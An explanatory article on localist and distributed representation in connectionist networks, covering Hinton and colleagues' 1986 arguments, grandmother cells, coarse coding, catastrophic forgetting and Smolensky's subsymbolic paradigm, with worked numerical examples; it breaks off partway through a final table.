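# Local and distributed representation in connectionism, and superposition in today's neural networks

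## Units, patterns and what it means for them to represent

Connectionism is an approach to psychology and artificial intelligence that models thinking with networks of simple, neuron-like elements. Connectionists have long disagreed about how such a network represents a concept. Some hold that a single element can stand for a dog, a word or a person. Others hold that a concept is a pattern of activity over many elements, each of which takes part in many concepts. Psychologists and neuroscientists debated this for decades, and the debate returned in the 2020s when researchers studying what happens inside large language models asked whether the individual neurons of those models mean anything by themselves.

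### Units, weights and layers

The elements of a connectionist network are its units. At any moment a unit has a single number, its activation. Connections link the units, and each connection has a weight, positive if it excites the unit at its far end and negative if it inhibits it. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, sets out the usual arithmetic. To find the total input x of unit j, multiply the activation y of each unit i that feeds it by the weight w on the connection, add up the products, and subtract a threshold θ:

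x_j = Σ_i y_i w_ji − θ_j

A binary unit takes the value 1 if this total is positive and 0 otherwise. A continuous unit passes the total through a smooth curve, commonly the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two fully active units feed a third through weights of 3 and −1, and the third unit's threshold is 1, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the logistic function gives an activation of about 0.73.

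Modelers usually arrange units in layers. Input units take their values from outside the network, output units give its answer, and hidden units lie between them. When a network is trained, nobody specifies what a hidden unit should stand for. A learning procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct, and the hidden units come to respond to whatever helps produce those outputs. Someone then has to find out what the units mean, whereas in a network wired by hand the designer has already decided. Researchers who study modern networks call the units neurons.

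The activations of a group of units at one moment form a list of numbers called the activation pattern. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) explains that each neuron has its own axis in this space, at right angles to all the others. A pattern with one active unit lies along an axis, and a pattern with several active units lies between axes. The dot product measures how far two patterns overlap. It is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, and it is zero when the patterns are at right angles.

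### Four animals in four units

Suppose that four binary units have to encode four animals. Here are two ways to do it.

| Animal | One unit per animal | Overlapping patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Bat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Dog | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Trout | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| Hawk | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |

The scheme with one unit per animal is a localist representation. The overlapping scheme is a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many items. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) made this definition standard.

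Under the localist scheme, an observer who sees unit 1 switch on knows that the animal is a bat. Under the overlapping scheme, it could be a bat or a hawk. Unit 2 is active for bats and dogs, so if both units are on, the animal must be a bat. Hinton and colleagues describe distributed codes in general as ones in which each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units together pick out the item that their sets share.

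Each unit here stands for a property. Unit 1 is on for animals with wings, unit 2 for animals with fur, unit 3 for animals without wings and unit 4 for animals that lay eggs. A fine-grained property represented by a single unit is called a microfeature. Because the units represent microfeatures, animals that are more alike have patterns that overlap more. The dot product of bat and dog is 1, while that of bat and trout is 0. Whatever the network learns about bats will therefore carry over in part to dogs and hawks. Under the localist scheme, every pair has a dot product of 0, so nothing carries over. But a code with overlapping patterns doesn't necessarily give similar animals similar patterns. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*, points out that a designer could assign the patterns at random and still identify every item. If the patterns for dog and trout were swapped,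 the code would identify animals as well as before, but the pattern for bat would overlap with the one for trout instead of the one for dog.

The example also shows that "local" and "distributed" are relative terms. The overlapping scheme is distributed with respect to animals and localist with respect to wings and fur. Hinton blamed much confusion on the failure to notice this. One can always invent a vocabulary in which a given network counts as localist. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, make the same point about the 1981 interactive activation model of reading. The model has a layer with one unit for each letter in each position, and a layer above it with one unit for each word. The letter layer is localist for letters and distributed for words.

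If unit 1 is removed, the localist layer shows no activity for bat, just as it would if no animal were there, while its patterns for dog, trout and hawk don't change. Under the overlapping scheme, the three remaining units show 100 for bat, 110 for dog, 011 for trout and 001 for hawk. All four patterns still differ, so an observer can still name every animal. But the scheme now tolerates less further damage, because bat and dog differ in one unit instead of two. If unit 3 is also removed, bat and dog become identical, and so do trout and hawk.

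A localist scheme can also protect against the loss of units by keeping copies. Földiák calculates that two units that each work 99% of the time, and fail independently, give a reliability of 99.99%. With eight units, two per animal, the scheme would survive the loss of any one. Using several units for each item is one thing people have meant by "distributed"; LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, following the philosopher Tim van Gelder, calls it "extended". By the 1986 definition the scheme is still localist, because no unit helps represent more than one animal.

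### How many items a code can tell apart

Local and distributed codes lie on one scale, the fraction of units active at once. Localist codes have one active unit per item, sparse codes have a small share of their units active, and dense codes have about half. The scale ends at half because a code with more than half its units active can swap its ones and zeros without losing information. Földiák compares a localist code to the letter keys of a keyboard, with one key per character, and a dense code to the binary strings a computer uses to store the same characters.

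With n binary units, a localist code distinguishes n items. If exactly k units are active for each item, there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) available patterns, one for each way to choose k units out of n. If every combination is allowed, there are 2^n.

| Code | Active units per item | Items with 4 units | Items with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localist | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Sparse | 5 of 100 | – | about 75 million |
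| Dense | exactly half | 6 | about 10^29 |
| Any pattern | any number | 16 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

The localist scheme for four animals therefore has no unit left for a fifth. The overlapping scheme can add a platypus, which has fur, lays eggs and has no wings, as the pattern 0111 without a new unit.

Information theory gives the same comparison unit by unit. A binary unit that is on with probability p conveys at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This limit is one bit if the unit is on half the time, and about 0.08 of a bit if it is on one time in a hundred. Hinton and colleagues saw this as a reason to keep more units active. It also underlies coarse coding, in which many broadly tuned units together specify a precise value.

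Capacity is a poor guide to which code is best, however. No animal will ever meet anything like 2^n situations, so most of a dense code's capacity goes unused. According to Földiák, dense patterns also interfere with each other during learning, they generally need slow training, and a layer can hold only one of them at a time. A localist code learns in a single trial and can represent any number of items together, but it does not generalize. Földiák favors sparse codes as the compromise. An associative memory, a network that returns a stored output when it receives the matching input, can also store far more input-output pairs if the patterns are sparse, because each pattern contains less information.

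In the table of animals, sparseness is a property of a row, the fraction of units that are on for that item. Selectivity is a property of a column, the fraction of items for which that unit is on. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, note that average sparseness and average selectivity must be equal for binary units but can differ for graded activations. A physiologist with one electrode in a brain sees a single column, and only the entries for the animals tested.

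### Response, effect and storage

That limitation matters because participants in the debate often treated three questions as one: what makes a unit active, what its activity causes, and where the network stores its knowledge.

Plaut and McClelland conclude that localist and distributed schemes can be hard to tell apart from activity alone. If an experimenter records from unit 1 of the overlapping scheme and presents a bat, a dog and a trout, the unit responds only to the bat. It looks like a bat detector, but it would also respond to a hawk. A localist unit can just as easily be mistaken for part of a distributed scheme. In the interactive activation model, the letters of "blur" partly activate the unit for "blue", so a unit that the designers dedicated to one word responds to two.

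We can see what a unit causes by adding another unit that should switch on only for animals that navigate by echo, in this case the bat. This echo unit has weights of 1 from the wings unit and the fur unit, and a threshold of 1.5. For a bat, the weighted input minus the threshold is 0.5, so the echo unit switches on. For every other animal the result is below zero, so it stays off. If we remove the wings unit again, an observer can still identify the bat from the remaining pattern, but the echo unit never switches on, so the network doesn't use that information. We can make the echo unit work without the wings unit by giving it weights of −1 from units 3 and 4 and a threshold of −0.5, but then losing unit 3 makes it respond to dogs. Losing one unit matters less in a large layer, because each unit contributes only a small part of the total.

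One has to test a trained network to find out how much removing a single unit matters. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone did so in 2005, in an experiment that LibreTexts describes. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, worked out how local each hidden unit's function was, and then deleted the units one at a time. Deleting units with more local functions caused more severe and more specific damage.

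The phrase "grandmother cell" comes from a joke about this step from response to effect. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces it to a course that Jerome Lettvin taught at MIT in about 1969. In Lettvin's story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 brain cells that respond only to a mother, however she is shown. He removes them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's 1969 novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Afterwards Portnoy understands the word "mother" and remembers his mother's blintzes, but has no idea who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed such cells in 1967, under the name "gnostic" units.

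*Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (accepted in 2016) reports no known case of a real patient losing the ability to recognize only one highly familiar object, and treats this as evidence against grandmother cells having any causal role. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if thousands of scattered cells stand for the same person, as in Lettvin's story, an injury would have to damage all of them and little else to cause such a loss.

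Horace Barlow took a position between the grandmother cell and the anonymous pattern in a 1972 paper subtitled "A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology". He held that individual cells stand for meaningful features, especially combinations of features that occur together too often to be chance. He thought that a small number of these cells together represent a percept, since no single cell could capture everything in it. William James had written of a single "pontifical" cell in 1890. Barlow called his cells "cardinal" because cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them. In the vocabulary above, Barlow's code is sparse, and its units are individually meaningful.

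A network stores knowledge in its weights, which persist when its activations change. In a localist network, the fact that bats navigate by echo can be stored in a single weight, from the bat unit to the echo unit. In the overlapping scheme, it is stored in several weights, which also affect how the network responds to a dog or a hawk. Hinton and colleagues conclude that an inactive pattern exists nowhere in the network. The weights allow the network to re-create it, but each weight helps to store many patterns, so one cannot point to where a particular memory is stored.

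A distributed pattern of activity does not imply distributed storage. When the interactive activation model processes the word "time", one unit for each of its four letters becomes active, and that pattern is distributed with respect to words. Yet the model's knowledge that "time" is a word lies entirely in the connections of one word unit. Plaut and McClelland observe that the model loses the word if that unit is deleted. They criticized the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had defended grandmother cells the year before, for using recordings of what cells respond to as evidence for claims about where knowledge is stored.

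### The dispute in dates

- **1972:** Barlow publishes his neuron doctrine.
- **1986:** The two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, usually called the PDP volumes, appear. *Distributed Representations* is a chapter of the first.
- **2009–2010:** Bowers argues for grandmother cells, and Plaut and McClelland reply.
- **2022:** Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study how networks represent more features than they have dimensions.
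- **2026:** Several groups argue that single neurons in language models are readable after all.

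## The case for distributed representation

Hinton and colleagues conceded at the start of their 1986 chapter that giving each concept its own unit is the natural way to build a network. Such a network is easy to understand and to wire by hand, because its structure mirrors that of the knowledge. They argued that overlapping patterns make better use of many simple units working in parallel, and that some useful abilities come with them automatically. They thought the best psychological evidence for distributed codes would be that their strengths and weaknesses match those of the human mind, so the weaknesses matter to the argument too.

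### Memory as pattern completion

People can recall something from a partial description, even if part of the description is wrong. The chapter's example is an actor who is intelligent and a politician, presumably Ronald Reagan. This kind of recall is hard for conventional computers, because they store each item at an address and need the address to retrieve it. A program can calculate an address from part of an item's content, but only if the programmer knows in advance which parts will serve as cues and the cues contain no errors. If a cue may be wrong, the program can't rule out an item for failing to match it, so it has to search for the item that fits best.

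In a distributed network, a partial description switches on some of the units, and these switch others on or off through their connections until the activation pattern settles. Hinton and colleagues suggest thinking of each weight as a weak rule of inference between two microfeatures. A positive weight between the wings unit and the eggs unit, for instance, is the rule that things with wings probably lay eggs. A pattern is stable if it violates these rules less than any neighboring pattern does. To store a new item, the network adjusts its weights until the item's pattern is stable.

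On this account, there is no sharp line between remembering and making things up. A pattern can be stable either because the network has met that item before or because the weights that store several other items happen to support it, and the person remembering may be unable to tell which. Hinton and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because psychologists since Frederic Bartlett in 1932 had found that human recall is partly reconstruction. They were more cautious about whether a network would settle on the best-fitting item, which they wrote was easy to imagine but harder to achieve. Using statistical mechanics, they could guarantee only that better-fitting items would come up more often.

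### Chimpanzees and onions

If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do. A distributed network makes this inference automatically. It stores the fact by changing the weights on connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network's response to gorillas changes too.

Now suppose you learn that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions. Your estimate for gorillas should fall, because a taste for onions now looks like a quirk of chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues point out that this requires more than similar patterns. One part of each pattern has to be identical for all apes, and the rest has to distinguish one kind of ape from another.

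A very small network shows how this works. It has one unit that is active for every ape and one unit for each species, and all of them feed an output that sums its weighted inputs. An output of 1 means "likes onions" and 0 means "does not". The weights start at zero. Whenever the output is wrong, the learning procedure changes the weights from the active units by the same small amount. Training cycles through all the facts until the output is right for every one.

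| Facts learned | Weight from "ape" | Weight from "chimpanzee" | Weights from "gibbon" and "orangutan" | Output for gorilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees like onions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chimpanzees do, gibbons and orangutans don't | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| All three do | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With only one fact, the network cannot distinguish a property of apes from a property of chimpanzees, so it gives half the credit to each. Later facts correct this split. The estimate for gorillas falls when the network learns that the other apes dislike onions, but it stays above zero, as Hinton and colleagues said it might.

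The same method can represent categories in general. The pattern for a category is part of the pattern for each of its members, and any set of microfeatures can define a category. The pattern for a chimpanzee can therefore share one set of active units with the patterns for all apes and another, overlapping set with the patterns for all pets.

### Interference

The generalization that helps with gorillas does harm when the facts are unrelated, and researchers then call it interference. Hinton and colleagues proposed to limit it by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. The small changes add up for the pattern being stored. For an unrelated pattern, some help and some hinder, so they mostly cancel out. Patterns at right angles to each other would prevent interference altogether, but also generalization.

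The onion network has the problem if it learns its facts one after another without practicing the old ones. It partly unlearns a fact about chimpanzees without receiving any new information about them. When it learns that gibbons dislike onions, the weight from the ape unit drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the output for chimpanzees drops from 1 to 0.75. After it learns about orangutans, the output for chimpanzees drops to 0.625.

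In larger networks the effect can be drastic. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) reviews the experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that brought it to wide attention. They trained a network on the 17 addition sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. By contrast, people who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen thought the problem had escaped notice for years because researchers knew about interference but described it as mild or easy to avoid.

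French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blamed catastrophic forgetting on the overlap between patterns. A look-up table has no overlap, so it can take in new entries without disturbing old ones, but it can't generalize. French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations and then a twelfth, and counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. The ordinary network needed 330 on average. French then reduced the overlap by altering the training so that for each input the most active hidden units became more active and the rest less active. Relearning took 81 cycles with one unit strengthened, 53 with two and 175 with three. With four or more, the benefit was gone.

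It makes sense that two active units worked better than one. Eight units give only eight patterns when one is active, too few for eleven associations, but 28 when two are. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* reports that the method failed on large data sets because it left too few hidden patterns for all the items.

Overlap only partly explains catastrophic interference. French's review describes work by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington, who first trained networks on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Later learning then caused no catastrophic interference, because new items resembled old ones and required few changes to the weights. So the damage is worst when a network learns arbitrary facts in sequence. McClelland, who co-wrote the 1986 chapter, later helped develop a theory in which the brain uses two memory systems for this reason. According to *Incorporating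 Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013), the cortex avoids learning arbitrary new information quickly because this would disrupt the structured knowledge it already holds. The hippocampus learns such facts rapidly instead, using sparse patterns that overlap much less.

### Coarse coding

In the chapter, Hinton and colleagues showed that a network can locate something more precisely with units that each respond to a large region than with units that each respond to a small one.

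Suppose 100 binary units encode the position of a dot on a square sheet with sides of length 1. A localist scheme divides the sheet into a 10 by 10 grid and gives each cell a unit. Accuracy can be measured by the number of different encodings that appear as the dot crosses the sheet in a straight line, which is 10 here. In two dimensions, a localist scheme's accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units.

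Under coarse coding, each unit responds to a dot anywhere in a circle of radius r. The circles have random positions and overlap. The encoding changes each time the moving dot crosses the edge of a circle. The dot passes through every circle whose center is within r of its path. Those centers lie in a strip of width 2r and length 1, so with n circles spread over the sheet, the dot passes through about 2rn of them. It enters and leaves each one, so the encoding changes about 4rn times, and accuracy is proportional to nr.

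| Radius | Units active for one dot | Encodings along the line, with 100 units | Units a localist grid would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 3 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 0.15 | about 7 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 0.20 | about 13 | 80 | 6,400 |

These figures don't account for the edges of the sheet. They also depend on the circles overlapping enough that the dot rarely returns to an earlier encoding when it leaves a circle.

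In a space with k dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder around the dot's path. The cylinder's cross-section grows with r^(k−1), so accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1). For example, the end of an edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius improves accuracy by a factor of 2^5, or 32. In one dimension the exponent is zero, so broader units do not improve accuracy.

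Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* gives a tidier version with square cells. A sheet of 30 by 30 fine cells takes 900 units at one per cell. Three grids of 10 by 10 coarse cells, each shifted diagonally by one fine cell from the last, cover the same sheet with 300 units, apart from a few extra at the borders. A dot activates one coarse cell in each grid, and the three active cells overlap in a single fine cell. On a line, the same method replaces 30 units with three sets of 10, which saves nothing. In three dimensions, it replaces 27,000 units with 3,000.

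Hinton and colleagues state that all of this works only if the features present at any one time are sparse. Coarse coding locates an isolated dot accurately but cannot tell close neighbors apart. If there are many dots on the sheet, each circle contains several, and the active units no longer show how the dots are arranged. Their rule of thumb is that the diameter of a circle should be about the distance between dots that are present together. With 25 evenly spread dots, that distance is 0.2, so the radius should be about 0.1. With 100 dots, the radius should be about 0.05, and the circles barely overlap. If there are so many dots that the units of a localist grid would be on half the time, coarse coding can only make things worse.

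Nearby dots activate nearly the same units, so they tend to have nearly the same effects on the rest of the network. The authors add that coarse coding is therefore useful only if the right response to each dot is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbors. In spatial tasks this is almost always true at a fine enough scale.

The derivation also assumes units without noise, whereas brain cells are noisy. Studies that include noise have reached more mixed conclusions. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, confirmed that the effect of broader tuning depends crucially on the number of dimensions. But Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, found that when the range of stimuli is limited, narrow tuning is better in one and two dimensions, and an optimal width exists only in three or more. Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs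 Wide Tuning Curves*, argue that there is no general answer, because the best width depends on how noise is correlated between cells. Fisher information, the usual measure of accuracy, can also mislead. *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes* (2020) shows that it leaves out large errors when cells fire rarely. The gains in the table above therefore can't be applied directly to the brain. The argument for broad tuning is stronger for features with many dimensions, such as the six-dimensional edge.

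### Words that share units

Hinton and colleagues extended the idea beyond space by replacing the circle with the set of items that a unit stands for. The designer's choice of sets then matters, which they illustrated with a tiny language whose strings consist of W or L, then I or E, then G or R. Only WIG and LEG are words. A decision unit that receives input from one unit per letter can't separate words from non-words, whatever its weights. WIG and LEG together contain the same letters as WEG and LIG, so the two words provide the same total input as the two non-words, and no threshold can accept both words and reject both non-words. Adding units for the pairs WI and LE to the one for G solves the problem. The network needs to represent the combinations that matter, but it doesn't need a unit for each word.

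They then turned to the case that seems to favor localist codes most, the link between a word's spelling and its meaning. Knowing what "cat" means doesn't help in working out what "cut" means, so generalization isn't useful here. With one unit per word, the network can attach any meaning to any spelling. They set out to show that a network with shared units could do this too.

The network has three layers. The bottom layer represents letters in their positions. Each unit in the middle layer responds to every word in a set defined by spelling, such as four-letter words beginning with HE. The top layer has a unit for each element of meaning, or sememe. A middle unit excites the sememe units for all the words in its set, and a sememe unit switches on only if every active middle unit excites it. When the input is "cat", the units for its sememes always switch on. A unit for a wrong sememe can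 also switch on if each of the active sets happens to contain some other word with that sememe.

To estimate how often this happens, let p be the proportion of words that have a given sememe, w the number of words in each set, and u the number of middle units that each word activates. A middle unit fails to excite the wrong sememe only if none of the other w − 1 words in its set has it, which has probability (1 − p)^(w−1). The probability that all u units excite it is therefore

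f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

If each word activates u units and each unit is active for w words, the vocabulary is w/u times as large as the middle layer. Using one unit per word would therefore require w/u times as many units.

| Words with a given sememe (p) | Active units per word (u) | Words per set (w) | Saving (w/u) | Chance of each wrong sememe (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.24 |
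| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.0074 |
| 1% | 10 | 80 | 8 | 0.0024 |
| 1% | 40 | 160 | 4 | 0.00012 |
| 1% | 100 | 400 | 4 | 0.16 |

Here too, the middle units can be quite unspecific only if each sememe belongs to few words. The chances in the last column are for each sememe separately, so they add up across sememes. In a language with 1,000 sememes and p at 1%, a word has about ten correct ones. The eightfold saving would add more than two wrong ones on average, which is a lot. The fourfold saving with 40 active units would add about one wrong sememe for every eight words. Hinton and colleagues expected real networks to make fewer errors than the formula predicts, because learning can adjust the weights that cause frequent errors, and connections among the sememe units can correct a meaning that is nearly right.

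In one simulation, 20 middle units linked 20 three-letter words to random meanings. After long training, the network gave exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time. It had as many middle units as words, so it saved no units over a localist network, but it showed that shared units can learn arbitrary pairings.

With one middle unit removed, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words. In 83 of those errors, it produced the exact meaning of a different word. The paper compares this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a person with brain damage may read PEACH aloud as "apricot". In the damaged network, PEACH still sends roughly the right input to the sememe units, which then settle on a similar meaning that the network has learned.

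In another test, adding noise to all the connections of the middle units cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. With retraining, accuracy recovered much faster than it had risen from that level during the original training. Performance also improved substantially on a few words left out of the retraining, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the other words.

### What the authors conceded

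Hinton and colleagues presented distributed representation as one way of implementing the more abstract theories of the time in parallel hardware, rather than as a rival to them. These theories included semantic networks, which link concepts in a labeled diagram, and production systems, which apply if-then rules. Hinton and colleagues added that the implementation makes a difference. If the brain uses distributed codes, a theorist may treat completing a memory or generalizing from an example as a basic operation, even though a conventional computer has no easy way to do either. The abstract theories might also describe only the coarse features of what the network does.

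They also conceded that localist networks can get many of the same results. When a localist network learns something about chimpanzees, activation can spread from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals, so the network also uses what it has stored about them. Many units are then active for a single concept, as in a distributed network, and they found it hard to distinguish the two kinds of network clearly. The remaining difference is that the localist network has one unit that stands for the concept. The network can attach a name to that unit, and a theorist can use it to identify what that part of the network represents.

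The chapter also leaves open the large problem of how a distributed network finds a good pattern for each concept. The patterns matter because their overlaps determine both what the network generalizes and what interferes. The chapter treats this problem as equivalent to finding the underlying regularities of the subject, and leaves it to the learning procedures in other chapters.

### Which advantages need distribution?

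These concessions suggest sorting the advantages by what they require. Some may require only that similar items share feature units, such as those for wings or fur, while others may require that no item has a dedicated unit.

Pattern completion and generalization need only shared features, as localists would later emphasize. A model that McClelland published in 1981 has one unit for each of 27 fictional members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each person's unit exchanges excitation with units for that person's name, gang, age, education, marital status and job. If you switch on "Shark" and "twenties", the unit for Ken, the only person who fits, becomes the most active and switches on the units for his other details. The model can generalize too. If you switch on "Jet", it activates the units for single, twenties and junior high school education, although no Jet has all three properties.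 The onion network also generalizes correctly with a dedicated unit for every species, because the species units share an ape unit.

Resistance to damage doesn't require distributed representation either, because a localist network can keep spare copies of its units. The PEACH errors depend partly on connections among the sememe units, which a localist network could also have. But in a localist network without spare copies, deleting the PEACH unit would remove all of the word's input to its meaning, leaving the sememe units with no nearly correct pattern to clean up.

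Representing more items than there are units requires the items to share units. Coarse coding and word sets do this, and they work as long as few features or sememes are active together. Sharing units also makes it easier to add new concepts. In a localist network, a new concept requires a unit that already has the right connections, and there is almost certainly no such unit. Suppose a network has a million units, each with random connections to 10,000 others, and the new concept requires connections to six particular units. A given unit has a one in a hundred chance of being connected to any one of the six and a one in a trillion chance of being connected to all of them, so the chance that any of the million units qualifies is about one in a million. Localists had proposed routing the connections through intermediate units. Hinton and colleagues accepted that such routes nearly always exist,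 but objected that each one takes up several units. A distributed network only has to make a new pattern stable, which it can do gradually, and it can also slowly split one concept into two.

The clearest case is the network's recovery of words it did not practice during retraining. The meanings were random, so these words did not benefit from any resemblance to the others. They recovered because the same weights stored all the words, so retraining on some removed noise from weights that the rest also used. Hinton and colleagues called this a "qualitative signature" of distributed representation, since a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it. Shared weights also caused McCloskey and Cohen's network to lose its old sums, because learning the new sums changed the weights that stored the old ones.

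## Smolensky's subsymbolic paradigm

Hinton and colleagues presented distributed networks as a way to implement the symbolic theories of their time. Paul Smolensky, who also contributed to *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), thought this conceded too much to those theories. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he argues that most human thinking follows exact laws only at the level of a network's units, so a theory stated in everyday concepts can only approximate it. He named this position the subsymbolic paradigm, because each unit stands for something finer than a symbol such as "coffee" or "go".

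### Rules and intuition

Smolensky starts from the difference between novices and experts. A physics student works through a problem by applying rules stated in words, such as "energy is conserved". Such rules suit a culture because many people can read them, different people get the same result from them, and beginners can use them. A conventional computer program models the student well, since a computer also carries out explicit instructions one at a time. But an experienced physicist often sees the answer without going through the rules, and a native speaker doesn't consult a grammar. Smolensky assigns these skills, along with perception and practiced movement, to what he calls the intuitive processor.

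The traditional view in cognitive science was that experts still follow rules, but unconsciously, and that these rules have the same form as conscious ones and concern the same concepts. Smolensky calls this the symbolic paradigm and gives three reasons why connectionists had lost faith in it. Programs built this way were brittle, much knowledge (common sense, for example) proved impractical to write down as rules, and researchers had learned almost nothing from the approach about how the brain represents knowledge. Several leading connectionists had spent years trying to make it work. Even so, Smolensky describes the alternative as resting on a hunch and thought a serious test was at least a decade away.

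In his alternative, the intuitive processor is a connectionist network, whose activations change over time according to a numerical equation. Smolensky also rejects the simplest account of what the units mean, in which each unit has the meaning of a word and each weight is an association between two words. A symbolic program gets its power by performing complicated operations on elements with simple meanings, but each unit in a network does only simple arithmetic. If the units also had simple meanings, he argues, the network might explain how quickly people name words, but it couldn't answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. So the complexity has to be in the meanings, and concepts have to be patterns of activity distributed over many units.

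Smolensky places everyday concepts at the conceptual level and individual units at the subconceptual level. His example is a model by Rumelhart and McClelland that turns English verbs into the past tense. At the conceptual level, the model turns "go" into "went". At the subconceptual level, it represents "go" as a pattern over a very large number of sound features, such as a rounded sound that comes after a front one and before a back one.

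The model was meant to explain why many children say "went" correctly when they are very young, later switch to "goed", and then return to "went". If a child had stored the rule "the past tense of *go* is *went*", it would be strange to lose it. On Smolensky's account, the child never had a separate rule for "went". The young child knows only a few verbs, most of them irregular, and the weights that produce "went" work well enough alongside the weights for the others. Most of the verbs the child learns next are regular, and they build up strong connections that produce "-ed". These overpower the old weights until new ones develop that cancel the "-ed" when the verb is "go". This is the interference described in the previous section. The explanation works only if children learn many regular verbs at about the time the errors begin.

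### Why Smolensky rejects "mere implementation"

Smolensky rejects the compromise that the mind runs a symbolic program on a connectionist network. A chess program gives a complete and exact account of the moves a computer will make, so a programmer can ignore the transistors. Smolensky denies that intuition has any such account at the conceptual level. He thinks descriptions at that level will be incomplete, vague or only roughly right, and that exact predictions require describing the units.

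Smolensky compares the two levels to classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics is an excellent approximation in many situations, and quantum mechanics explains when it works and why. Similarly, he expects the conceptual level to describe conscious rule-following quite precisely. A network could store a verbal rule as an activation pattern, retrieve it from part of its content when needed, and carry it out. It would work slowly, one rule at a time, like the physics student. As it did so, its learning procedure would adjust the weights that lead directly from problem to answer. After enough practice, these would produce the answer before the network had retrieved the first rule. Smolensky suggests that people are conscious only of large patterns that stay stable for a while, which would explain why experts are no longer aware of the rules they once followed.

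Computers and networks can simulate each other, which led some people to conclude that connectionism had nothing new to offer. Smolensky replies that when a program simulates a network, its symbols stand for activations and weights, not for concepts such as verbs or coffee, so the program is not a symbolic theory in the traditional sense.

Smolensky also wrote that it would be a genuine defeat if a symbolic program gave an exact and complete account of intuitive behavior, since connectionism would then be mere implementation. Evidence for his side is harder to recognize, because a symbolic theory that fits people's behavior only roughly may be approximating a network, or it may just be the wrong symbolic theory.

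Smolensky places the subconceptual level above the level of brain cells. His units resemble neurons in having continuous states and adjustable connections, but they have no position in space, and they exchange graded values, whereas distant neurons exchange discrete signals. He also concedes that what the units represent is still rather close to the conceptual level. Modelers usually took their features from existing theories, such as phonetics for the past-tense model. Smolensky hopes to replace this borrowing with better methods, such as analyzing the hidden units of trained networks, but reports at best modest success so far.

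### One state, two descriptions

Smolensky had already treated the relation between the levels geometrically in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", his chapter in the second PDP volume. A layer's state is a point in a space whose axes are the units, and the units' activations are its coordinates. We can also describe the same state with a set of patterns as the axes, by listing how strongly each pattern is present. If the patterns stand for concepts, this second list is a conceptual description of the state.

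Take a layer with two units, whose activations are a₁ and a₂. Let pattern P be the two units equally active, and let pattern Q be unit 1 active and unit 2 equally negative. The axes for P and Q are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes for the units. The strengths of the patterns are

p = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and q = (a₁ − a₂)/√2

Dividing by √2 keeps distances the same in both descriptions. Now suppose that at each step every unit takes half of its own previous activation plus 0.3 times the other unit's:

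new a₁ = 0.5a₁ + 0.3a₂
new a₂ = 0.3a₁ + 0.5a₂

Adding these equations shows that the sum of the activations shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step, and subtracting them shows that the difference shrinks to 0.2 of its value. In terms of patterns, therefore,

new p = 0.8p
new q = 0.2q

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Strength of P | Strength of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
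| 1 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 2.26 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.81 | 0.06 |

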